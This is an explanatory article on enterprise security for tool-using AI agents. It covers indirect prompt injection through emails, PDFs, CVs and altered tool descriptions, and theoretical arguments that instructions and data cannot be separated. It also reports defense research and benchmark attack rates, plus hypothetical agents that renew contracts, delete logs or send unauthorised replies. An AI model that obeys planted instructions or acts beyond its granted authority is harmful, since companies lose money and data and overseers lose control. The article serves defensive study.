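# Tool-using AI agents as a source of untrusted data and unpredictable actions in enterprise security

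## How tool-using agents work and what enters their context

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces more text. It acts through tools, which are functions or services the agent can call, such as a web search, an email account, a database or a command line. Companies use agents to process invoices, answer customers, repair software and search internal documents, so the agents hold accounts and permissions much like an employee's.

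The security problem comes from what agents read. Much of that text comes from outside the company, in emails from suppliers, web pages written by strangers and output from tools run by other firms. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that each input is useful because it affects later behaviour, and that any input can therefore influence any action. An agent that can learn of a new delivery date from an email can also, in principle, take a new bank account number from one.

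### The agent loop

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers usually call this software the harness. It passes instructions, context and tool results to the model. To open a file or send an email, the model produces text requesting the action, and the harness performs it with whatever permissions the company has granted.

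The cycle that joins the two parts is the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps apply to an agent that handles invoices:

1. A user gives the agent a task. The harness places the task in a prompt, together with standing instructions, a description of every available tool and some facts about the working environment.
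2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out, for instance by opening an invoice.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model.
5. The model produces its next request or its final answer from everything the prompt now contains.

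Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model produces a message for the user. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that in Codex each old prompt forms the exact beginning of the next one. If the agent opens an invoice with its third tool call, the invoice's text is therefore still in the context at the fortieth, when the model may be deciding whether to pay. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary. Such a summary can keep the substance of an outsider's text but lose the record of who wrote it.

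*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the agent loop formally. At step *t*, the agent samples its next action from *f*(*p*, *Tr*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *M*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *f* is the language model, *p* is the user's request, *Tr*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the sequence of earlier actions and their results, and *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's stored memory. The user writes only *p*, which stays the same length while *Tr* grows with every tool call. In a long task, the user's words are therefore a small and shrinking share of the input that determines the next action. Because the agent samples its actions, the same context can produce different actions on different runs.

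### One invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent handle the same invoice workflow. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and vendor record, notices anything odd, and either proceeds or asks someone. The program very quickly applies the same fixed validation and payment rules every time, and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

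Now suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew it. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount may be within the payment limit, so every system the agent uses may permit the payment. But renewal means signing a contract, which the company has not authorised the agent to do. An employee would recognise this as a new commitment and escalate it, and a conventional program would stop because it has no rule for renewals. In this hypothetical example, the agent exceeds its authority without an attacker or a malfunction, because it plausibly infers that renewing the subscription would help.

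Conventional software avoids this because its developers wrote down its possible courses of action beforehand. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) explains that an agent's model instead infers the course of action at run time from the user's prompt and what it observes. Nobody has the full set of functions and sequences in advance, so a tester cannot work through them all as they could the branches of a payment program. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI company Perplexity in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, conclude that this makes it harder to enumerate undesirable behaviours or to verify formally that a system is safe.

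### What the invoice agent reads

In a June post on agent security, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that connects to the company's master list of approved vendors, to supplier correspondence through an Outlook connector, and to a third-party service that checks banking details against an outside database. The vendor list and the third-party service connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

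Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whoever offers a tool runs a server. The agent's harness requests a list of tools from the server, which returns a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the expected inputs for each. The model picks a tool based on those descriptions, the harness sends the call, and the server returns a result. MCP's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 specification, allows results to contain text, images, audio, links and embedded files. It also allows a server to change its list of tools over time.

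Give Microsoft's agent a web search, a memory and a second agent to work with, and its inputs look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The employee, and the author of anything the employee pastes in | The employee's identity; seldom the origin of pasted text |
| Supplier emails | Anyone who has the address, including someone inside a supplier's hijacked account | The sending domain and the attachments; the content only by asking the supplier through another channel |
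| PDF invoices | The supplier, or anyone who altered the file on its way | Amounts and order numbers against its own records; hidden text only with a separate scan |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often any visitor who can post a comment or review | Very little beforehand, since a page can change between visits |
| Vendor records | Employees, internal software and agents with write access, often copying from suppliers' documents | Access rights and change logs; the origin of copied text only if the log keeps it |
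| Tool descriptions | The operator of the tool's server | The wording at approval, and again after each change if someone looks |
| Tool results | The operator, and the authors of whatever the tool fetched | Format and plausibility; rarely the source behind a result |
| Memory | The user, the agent itself, and other agents or tools with permission | Every entry, if the company holds the store and records who wrote each one |
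| Other agents' output | The other agent, and the authors of whatever it read | Which agent sent it; what that agent had read only if it keeps a record |

Tool descriptions enter the context before the agent has called anything. In Microsoft's example, as The Hacker News (2026) retells it, the company approves the bank-checking service without a real security review. An attacker later updates the tool, keeping its name and visible summary but adding a hidden instruction to the description. The example is illustrative, and Microsoft names no victim, but it shows that a one-time approval covers only the text as it stood that day. Model Context Protocol's draft specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. Even a failed call brings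 in outside text, because the specification advises passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and try again.

Memory can also carry untrusted data from one task to another. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a design in which the harness writes entries at the user's request, and the agent writes others when it judges an observation worth keeping. A search step later picks some of these entries and inserts them into a new prompt. A false statement in a supplier's email can therefore be saved as fact and reappear in a task weeks later, when nobody has the email open.

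Each new connection adds sources of outside text to an agent's context. An agent that reads PDFs from a single folder has one such source. A mailbox adds text from anyone who can email it, and web search adds text from anyone who can publish online. A third-party tool lets its operator add text through both the tool's description and its results. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the agency's American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, concludes that every component widens the attack surface. If any input can influence any action, an agent with six inputs and three possible actions has eighteen input-action pairs. Adding a connector with two inputs and one action raises the number to thirty-two. Most of these pairs are harmless, but someone has to review them all to identify the ones that aren't.

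Companies are adding connections quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in the directory for its Claude models. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the upward trend is clear enough.

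### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the agent places instructions in content the agent will read, so that it follows them instead of its user's request.

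Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They also classified the ways planted text can reach a model. An attacker can send it by email, or put it on a public page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve. A user can copy it from an attacker's site and paste it in. It can also be placed in an image or delivered in stages. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. In Bing's browser sidebar, web page text hidden from the user was enough to affect the model. These demonstrations on 2023 systems show that the attack can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

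*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an office example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the system to approve the application. The candidate does this without having an account on the recruiter's system or breaking into anything.

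People use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, and uses "jailbreaking" for attempts by users to talk a model into saying something forbidden. He insists on the distinction because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, when their own data is at risk.

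A misled model can cause a security incident when it has access to tools. Microsoft (2026) points out that an agent relies on natural-language input to determine which tools to use and how, so a crafted document can lead it to take unauthorised actions "without directly compromising the underlying systems". The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or install malware, because the agent uses permissions it legitimately holds.

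### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

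The compiler's code was correct. The problem, in Hardy's account, was that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would need a token from the user to write debugging output, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no token for it.

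An agent has the same two sources of authority, but many more people can send it requests. When the invoice agent calls the payment system, it presents a valid company credential, which doesn't show whether the payment request came from a clerk or from page three of a supplier's PDF. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case in procurement. A company grants an agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted identity taking every action. In another of their hypothetical cases, an employee without administrator rights asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

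The confused deputy problem that Hardy described could be fixed, but David C doubts that it can be fixed in language models, calling them "inherently confusable" because they do not firmly separate instructions from data.

### Dangerous combinations, reach and blast radius

For a company with dozens of possible connections, the practical question is which ones to keep apart. Willison proposed a test in June 2025 that has since become common currency. He warns against any agent that combines three things:

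- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

With all three in place, an attacker who controls one piece of content can get the agent to fetch the private data and send it away. Removing any one of them prevents this particular theft. The third is easy to overlook, since a web request, a loaded image or a link for the user to click can each carry data out. A single connection can supply all three. Willison's example is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. An ordinary mailbox that an agent can read and send from also supplies all three.

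More often, different people approve an agent's tools at different times. In a March post on its project blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore attributes the risk to the session as a whole rather than to any one server. Whether a tool that searches emails is safe depends on what else the agent can use. The protocol lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or as reaching outside systems, and a client could use these labels to spot a dangerous combination. But the labels are optional, many servers omit them, and a malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

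Willison's test is about data theft and should be used only to assess that risk. The agent that renews a subscription passes because it needs no untrusted content and sends out no secrets. An agent that follows a planted instruction to delete records also passes if it cannot communicate externally.

OpenAI's guide gives two broader measures that cover such cases. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. Its blast radius is the harm it could still cause with the enforced security controls in place. Suppose the invoice agent can pay any account, but the payment system holds every payment to a new account until a second person approves it. This control makes the blast radius much smaller without changing the reachable surface.

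A control on one action may not restrict another. In its guide, OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each message stops the agent from sending one on its own, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, which may leak by another permitted path. OpenAI also asks what the most consequential outcome is that an agent can complete before someone else has to decide. This question is useful for irreversible actions, such as transferring funds or disclosing information.

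### Outsiders and accidents

An agent can do harm because an outsider steered it, or because it acted unexpectedly with no outsider involved. NIST separates the two in its notice, putting adversarial data such as indirect prompt injection in one category and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models in another. (It has a further category for models with deliberately planted backdoors, where the fault lies in the model and not in what it reads.)

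The subscription renewal was an accident. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* describes another, in which an add-on extracts the text of a PDF into one long string. The agent then mistakes a table header for the name of a code repository and uses it instead of the destination the user chose, which the PDF's author did not intend. Li and colleagues add more routine failures, such as recovery mechanisms that repeat an action already taken, or memory updates that store a wrong fact for later use.

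An accident and an attack can both result in a payment that should not have gone out, but a failure rate has to be read differently for each. Suppose an agent goes wrong once in a thousand tries. A company might accept that rate for accidents with modest consequences. An attacker, however, can keep sending emails, and if each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the probability that at least one in a thousand works is about 63 per cent. Attackers also change their wording after each failure. But an attacker needs a way in, while an agent can misjudge a task even inside a network that no outsider can reach.

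Either kind of error can spread, because an agent's output becomes input for other systems. Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023 that a model that both reads and sends email could pass planted instructions from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm. In the Australian agency's procurement scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. Li and colleagues warn that when agents share files and memory, one may trigger another's actions with no clear chain of authorisation, making it hard for investigators to tell which agent was responsible.

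The invoice agent can do this during ordinary work. It copies a supplier's new address and a line of notes from a PDF into the vendor record. The next agent to open that record finds an entry in the company's own database, under the name of an internal account. *Agent-Sentry* classes tools that read a user's own contacts and drafts as trusted because they work on data the email client manages internally. That is reasonable as long as no agent has written to the contacts or drafts. If one has, the text may still be the supplier's, and only a provenance record of where the content came from and who could have changed it would show that.

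## Theoretical arguments about separating instructions from data

David C's doubt about repairing language models rests on a comparison with databases. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL, and SQL injection works when a program pastes outside text straight into a query. Developers can rule this out with parameterised queries, where the program sends a query with placeholders and the database determines what the query will do before the values are filled in. If a supplier enters a command as its company name, the database just stores it as an odd name in the vendor table.

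The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's invoice into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with no separate slot for data, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. David C infers that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no equivalent. For example, "Pay within 30 days" is a term of sale on an invoice but an order in a message from the finance director.

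This explains why the database remedy doesn't carry over to language models. It doesn't rule out other remedies, and David C presents the conclusion only as likely. In June 2026, three independent researchers published a mathematical version of the argument with a stronger conclusion.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a model that receives trusted text written by the developer, followed by untrusted text such as an invoice. An embedding function turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and a given token gets the same vector whichever text it comes from. The model uses these vectors to compute a probability for each action it could take. The paper's theorem concerns the actions that carry authority: refusing a request, authorising a tool call, choosing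 which policy applies and writing to memory.

Their security property, semantic-faithful control, allows these decisions to depend on what the untrusted text means but not on how someone encoded it. Write *Y*<sub>ctrl</sub>(*s*, *u*) for the probabilities of the authority-carrying actions. The property requires that, for every *s* and every pair *u* and *u′* with the same meaning for the task,

*Y*<sub>ctrl</sub>(*s*, *u*) = *Y*<sub>ctrl</sub>(*s*, *u′*).

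If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, the second time with some Latin letters replaced by identical-looking Cyrillic ones, the agent must give the payment call exactly the same probability both times. Pant and colleagues considered a stricter property, under which untrusted text has no influence at all, but this would prevent the agent from even answering a question about a document.

The theorem applies to systems that meet three conditions:

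- Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal computation.
- No mechanism beyond an outsider's reach keeps the two apart. A token's position doesn't count, because it records where the token stands and not who wrote it. Delimiters made of ordinary tokens don't count either, because an outsider can type them.
- The decisions that carry authority come out of that shared computation.

An agent meets all three if its model is an ordinary one and nothing else decides when to call the payment tool.

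The proof begins with a guessing problem. Imagine a judge who sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. The judge knows exactly how often each source produces each vector and always names the likelier one, which is the best anyone can do. If the two sources are equally common, the judge's error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The judge errs only when a vector that both sources can produce came from the less likely one. The two distributions share a probability of 1 − TV, and the judge gets half of it wrong, which gives the formula. With TV = 0.9, the error is ½ × 0.1, or 5 per cent. With TV = 0.98, it is ½ × 0.02, or 1 per cent. The error is zero only if the distributions don't overlap.

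Words such as "the" and "should" appear in both instructions and data, so the two overlap when single tokens are considered without context. This overlap can be measured by counting tokens. Pant and colleagues compared collections of developers' standing instructions with 50,000 chat messages from users and found that the two shared between 52 and 55 per cent of their probability, depending on how they split the text into tokens. By the formula, a judge who saw one token at a time would be wrong about 26 or 27 per cent of the time.

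### How an invoice reaches the decision to pay

A model sees tokens in context, so the second step of the proof follows the untrusted text through the computation. Current language models are mostly transformers, which combine information from different tokens by a process called attention. At the position where the model is about to write, it gives a weight to every earlier position, transforms each position's vector, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. If *T* is the set of trusted positions, *U* the untrusted ones, α<sub>j</sub> the weight on position *j* and *v*<sub>j</sub> its transformed vector, the sum is

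*h* = Σ<sub>j∈T</sub> α<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>j∈U</sub> α<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>.

A request to call a tool is also text, so the model produces it this way too. Suppose 30 per cent of the weight falls on a supplier's invoice when the model is deciding whether to request a payment. The supplier's words then account for 30 per cent of the weighting in *h*, and nothing in that single vector marks which part came from them. Setting the invoice's weights to zero would prevent this influence, but the agent could then no longer read the amount due.

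This kind of influence is harmless in itself, since a payment should depend on the invoice. The third step is therefore to ask whether training can confine it to the proper channels. Anyone can write the same content in a practically unlimited number of ways, by paraphrasing it, translating it, changing characters or adding meaningless strings. Training covers a finite number of these versions, and correct behaviour on them doesn't logically entail correct behaviour on the others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input.

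### How much the theorem establishes

Pant and colleagues can count the overlap between instructions and data for single tokens, but they assume it for vectors in context. They argue that a model with fully separated representations couldn't process both kinds of text in one space. This doesn't establish overlap, because two sets of vectors can occupy different regions of the same space. Pant and colleagues also measured the distance between the two kinds of text inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 300 samples of each. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer they examined to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by the last. These results are consistent with the assumption but don't confirm it, because their statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, doesn't convert into TV. Two distributions can score low on it because they lie close together, yet not overlap at all.

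Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide better support in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained classifiers on a model's internal vectors for identical passages under different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When text written like a user's message was tagged as a tool result, the classifiers still rated it as mostly the user's. A harness that strips forged tags from incoming text therefore removes only one of the cues that models use.

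Pant and colleagues also draw a slightly stronger conclusion than their argument supports. They show that finite training doesn't determine how the model behaves on other inputs, and then state that the property fails on those inputs. But it may still hold there. An agent that refuses every tool call, whatever it reads, even satisfies the property perfectly, though it would be useless. Their argument does show that training alone can't guarantee the property. A company that needs a guarantee therefore can't rely on training alone, but one that can tolerate a low failure rate still has to find out what that rate is.

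Even a tiny difference in probability between two spellings of an invoice violates the property, so a violation need not be a successful attack. Satisfying the property doesn't make an agent safe either, because an agent that obeys every instruction it finds in an invoice, however the supplier spells it, still treats equivalent texts alike. Pant and colleagues' experiment demonstrated neither a successful attack nor a violation. They tried five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The length and wording of the replies changed, which shows that the untrusted text had some influence, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't violate the property as they define it.

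The formula also doesn't give an attack success rate. An error of 1 per cent means that an ideal judge would misattribute one in a hundred ordinary samples. An attack succeeds only if the agent acts on the text, which it may do even when it identifies the source correctly. Attackers can also make their text resemble the developer's more closely than ordinary samples do. If this lowers TV from 0.98 to 0.5, the judge's error rises from 1 to 25 per cent. Pant and colleagues say they expect the error to approach 50 per cent, the rate of blind guessing, as attackers put in more effort, but they don't prove it.

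Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, reach a similar result with a shorter argument. They argue that if a system judges from content alone which text is a command, an attacker could write some text that has a non-zero probability of passing as a trusted instruction. They only sketch the proof, and "non-zero" could mean one in two or one in a billion. They also say that the theorem doesn't mean every deployment will be compromised.

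Neither result covers systems in which something other than the model decides what is allowed. If a second person must approve payments to new accounts, the theorem still covers the agent's request, but the request alone can't move the money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) builds on this exemption and proposes treating the model as an untrusted component. Pant and colleagues also exempt models that process the two kinds of text in separate encoders, or that structurally block attention from untrusted text to the computation that controls actions.

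### Marking data inside the model

Even simple markers around pasted text help models distinguish it from the user's own comments. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) studied cases where a user pastes a text for editing and types a casual comment on the next line, and the model works the comment into the edited text. All 20 models tested made this mistake, at rates from 7.7 to 66.7 per cent. Markers significantly reduced the rate in 19 of them. The rate fell from 19 to 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32 to 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Both rates fell to zero when the prompt also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers. However, the comments were harmless, and no attacker was trying to forge a marker.

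A marker that an outsider cannot type has to be encoded below the level of text. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put it in the embeddings. The harness labels each token as instruction or data. The model then splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "pay" therefore has a different vector in a user's request than in an invoice. Existing models can adopt the scheme with some further training, for which Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples that included no attacks.

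Tests of ASIDE used a method from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2025), which introduced a formal measure of separation. The tester places an unrelated instruction once among the instructions and once among the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case but not in the second. ASIDE raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models with ordinary delimiters, with little loss of usefulness. Pant and colleagues cite it as an early instance of the separation their theorem requires.

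The results also show that a model can encode which tokens are data and still follow instructions contained in them. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100 per cent accuracy at the first layer. The attack success rate for that model fell from 13.6 to 4.1 per cent on one set of indirect injections, but only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent on another. Averaged over all six models, the rate on the second set fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent. The rotation does have an effect, since the model carried out the injected words almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave them the vectors reserved for instructions.

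The tested models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, and every test was a single exchange with roles fixed in advance. An agent's inputs are harder to label. The harness would have to record, for instance, that a note in the vendor record came from a supplier's PDF. If it labels the note as trusted, the rotation preserves the error.

### Training models to rank instructions

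OpenAI and others have tried to get the same result by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by authority. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the system message from the model's provider comes first, then the developer, the user and finally the tools. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through the sources in that order, keeping only the responses that satisfy each source's instructions. If no response would be left, the model ignores that source.

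Suppose an agent follows the rule that a developer's instructions override any instructions in the documents it reads. If the developer permits payments only to accounts on file and a PDF contains an instruction to pay a new account, the agent must refuse the payment. But the rule applies only when instructions conflict. If an invoice contains an instruction to renew a subscription and nobody has forbidden renewals, the rule as written doesn't block the request.

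Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions. A second model wrote the lower-ranked messages and revised them after each failure, and a short program checked whether the response had followed the higher-ranked instruction. After training, the model resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed set of agent injections, up from 44 per cent. In a harder test, 127 paid workers attacked tasks like those used in training, such as keeping a password secret, and refined their attempts as they went. They broke 36.2 per cent of tasks with the original model, 11.7 per cent with the trained one, and 7.1 per cent when a monitor also checked the responses.

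These results are consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that the rate is zero. The rate may still become low enough to tolerate. Companies already accept occasional errors from employees and spam filters, and an agent that sorts incoming mail can misfile a message without much harm. A mistaken payment can do more damage. With the trained model and the monitor, about 0.2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. If every email to an invoice agent had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 500 emails on average to succeed once, and sending that many is easy. Whether that risk is tolerable depends mostly on the largest payment the agent can make. The 0.2 per cent figure comes from password puzzles and similar tasks, so it illustrates the calculation but is weak evidence about any real invoice agent.

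A low attack rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between carrying out an instruction found in data, processing it as content, and ignoring it. A model asked to translate an email should translate any instruction in it too. If the model leaves the instruction out, an ordinary security test counts this as a success, even though the reader of the translation won't know the instruction was there.

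In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, against the original model. They asked both models to summarise emails containing known attacks and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email the attacker wanted, but the original flagged 89.8 per cent of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6 per cent. In another test, the user asked only for a summary, but a routine business email said the assistant could reply. The original model sent an unauthorised reply about half the time, and SecAlign did so in 85 per cent of cases. These results cover one training method on one open model, and newer methods may do better. They do show that a model can learn to resist familiar attacks without learning whose permission it needs.

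### False information without an instruction

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider that last problem the more basic one. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The added sentence contains no instruction, but it matters whether it is true, and an agent that disregards all such statements will also disregard real approvals.

They build their own impossibility argument on this. Two situations look identical to the agent, but in one the approval is real and in the other an attacker invented it. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability *p* in both, so it accepts the false claim with probability *p* and rejects the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.9, it pays nine in ten fraudulent requests and blocks one in ten honest ones. Training can change *p*, but the two error rates always add up to 1. The agent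 can only tell the situations apart with further evidence, such as a signed approval or a call to the department head. The argument doesn't establish that every agent will face such a pair, since that depends on what the agent can check.

Instructions in outside text can also be legitimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that learns to use a software interface from a web page. The agent is useful because it follows the directions on that page, and a rule against obeying anything labelled as data would stop it from doing so. The paper lists how to define separation precisely as an open research question, and adds that separation alone would probably not be enough.

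*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Jeong and Xing, 2026) describes attacks in which false data is disguised as something the agent trusts, such as a record of where a message came from. The agent then takes a harmful action without following any planted instruction. Jeong and Xing found these attacks effective against both standalone models and complete agents.

The same limit applies to databases. If a fraudster emails the invoice agent a new bank account number for a real supplier, a parameterised query will store the number safely as data, and the next payment will go to the fraudster. The company can prevent this by confirming the change with the supplier through a contact it already has on file.

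## Laboratory tests of agents that read hostile content

Pant and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee from training alone, but it doesn't give the rate at which attacks succeed. Researchers estimate that rate in the laboratory by planting instructions in content that an agent will read during an ordinary task and counting how often the agent carries them out.

### How a test is built

A tester might ask an invoice agent to list the month's unpaid bills. The tester then writes an instruction into something one of the agent's tools will return, such as a supplier's PDF. The instruction tells the agent to do something the user never mentioned, perhaps pay a new account. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether the payment went through. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers also check whether the agent completed the user's own task, because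 an agent that does nothing would get a perfect security score.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of this kind. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 tools that a user might call with 62 that an attacker might want to trigger. The model receives a user's request and a ready-made tool result containing a planted instruction, and the testers check which tool it requests next. Some planted instructions are meant to harm the user directly, for example by moving money, and others to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. GPT-4, when prompted to reason before each action, followed the planted instruction in 24 per cent of cases. The rate nearly doubled when the testers reinforced the instruction with a standard opening.

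Because InjecAgent gives the agent the poisoned result directly, it can't show whether the agent would have opened that document on its own. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *AgentDojo*, which runs the whole agent loop in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking environments. They wrote 97 user tasks and combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. After each run, code checks the state of the environment, such as the list of bank transactions. The models of the time completed fewer than 66 per cent of the user tasks with no attack present, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Some attacks failed because agents that struggle with the user's tasks also struggle with the attacker's.

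AgentDojo's original attacks were also generic. In January 2025, NIST staff reported a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's environments. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) developed new attacks for the exercise, the strongest of which succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The model and environments were the same, so the 11 per cent figure mostly reflected weak attacks.

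Tests of this generation are now largely too easy for current models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as saturated by the company's latest models, meaning that scores are too close to perfect to tell one model from another. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason. The system cards (reports that accompany new models) that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 give injection results from newer tests and include no scores for InjecAgent or AgentDojo.

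### Attacks from public competitions

Many of the newer attacks come from public competitions, where participants try to hijack agents built on several developers' models. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran one in 2025 in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3 per cent, succeeded.

Gray Swan has since worked with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers to turn entries from its competitions into a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The agents write code, call tools or operate a computer through its graphical interface. The attackers' goals include stealing data, destroying it and moving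 money.

An attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 4.8 per cent against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5. The most robust model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 per cent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a rate of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks from the same benchmark, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

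The average for Fable 5.1 combines very different results for different kinds of agent. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3 per cent when it wrote code and never when it called tools. An invoice agent that clicks through suppliers' web portals therefore resembles the benchmark's worst case, but would resemble its best case if the same model read the invoices through a tool.

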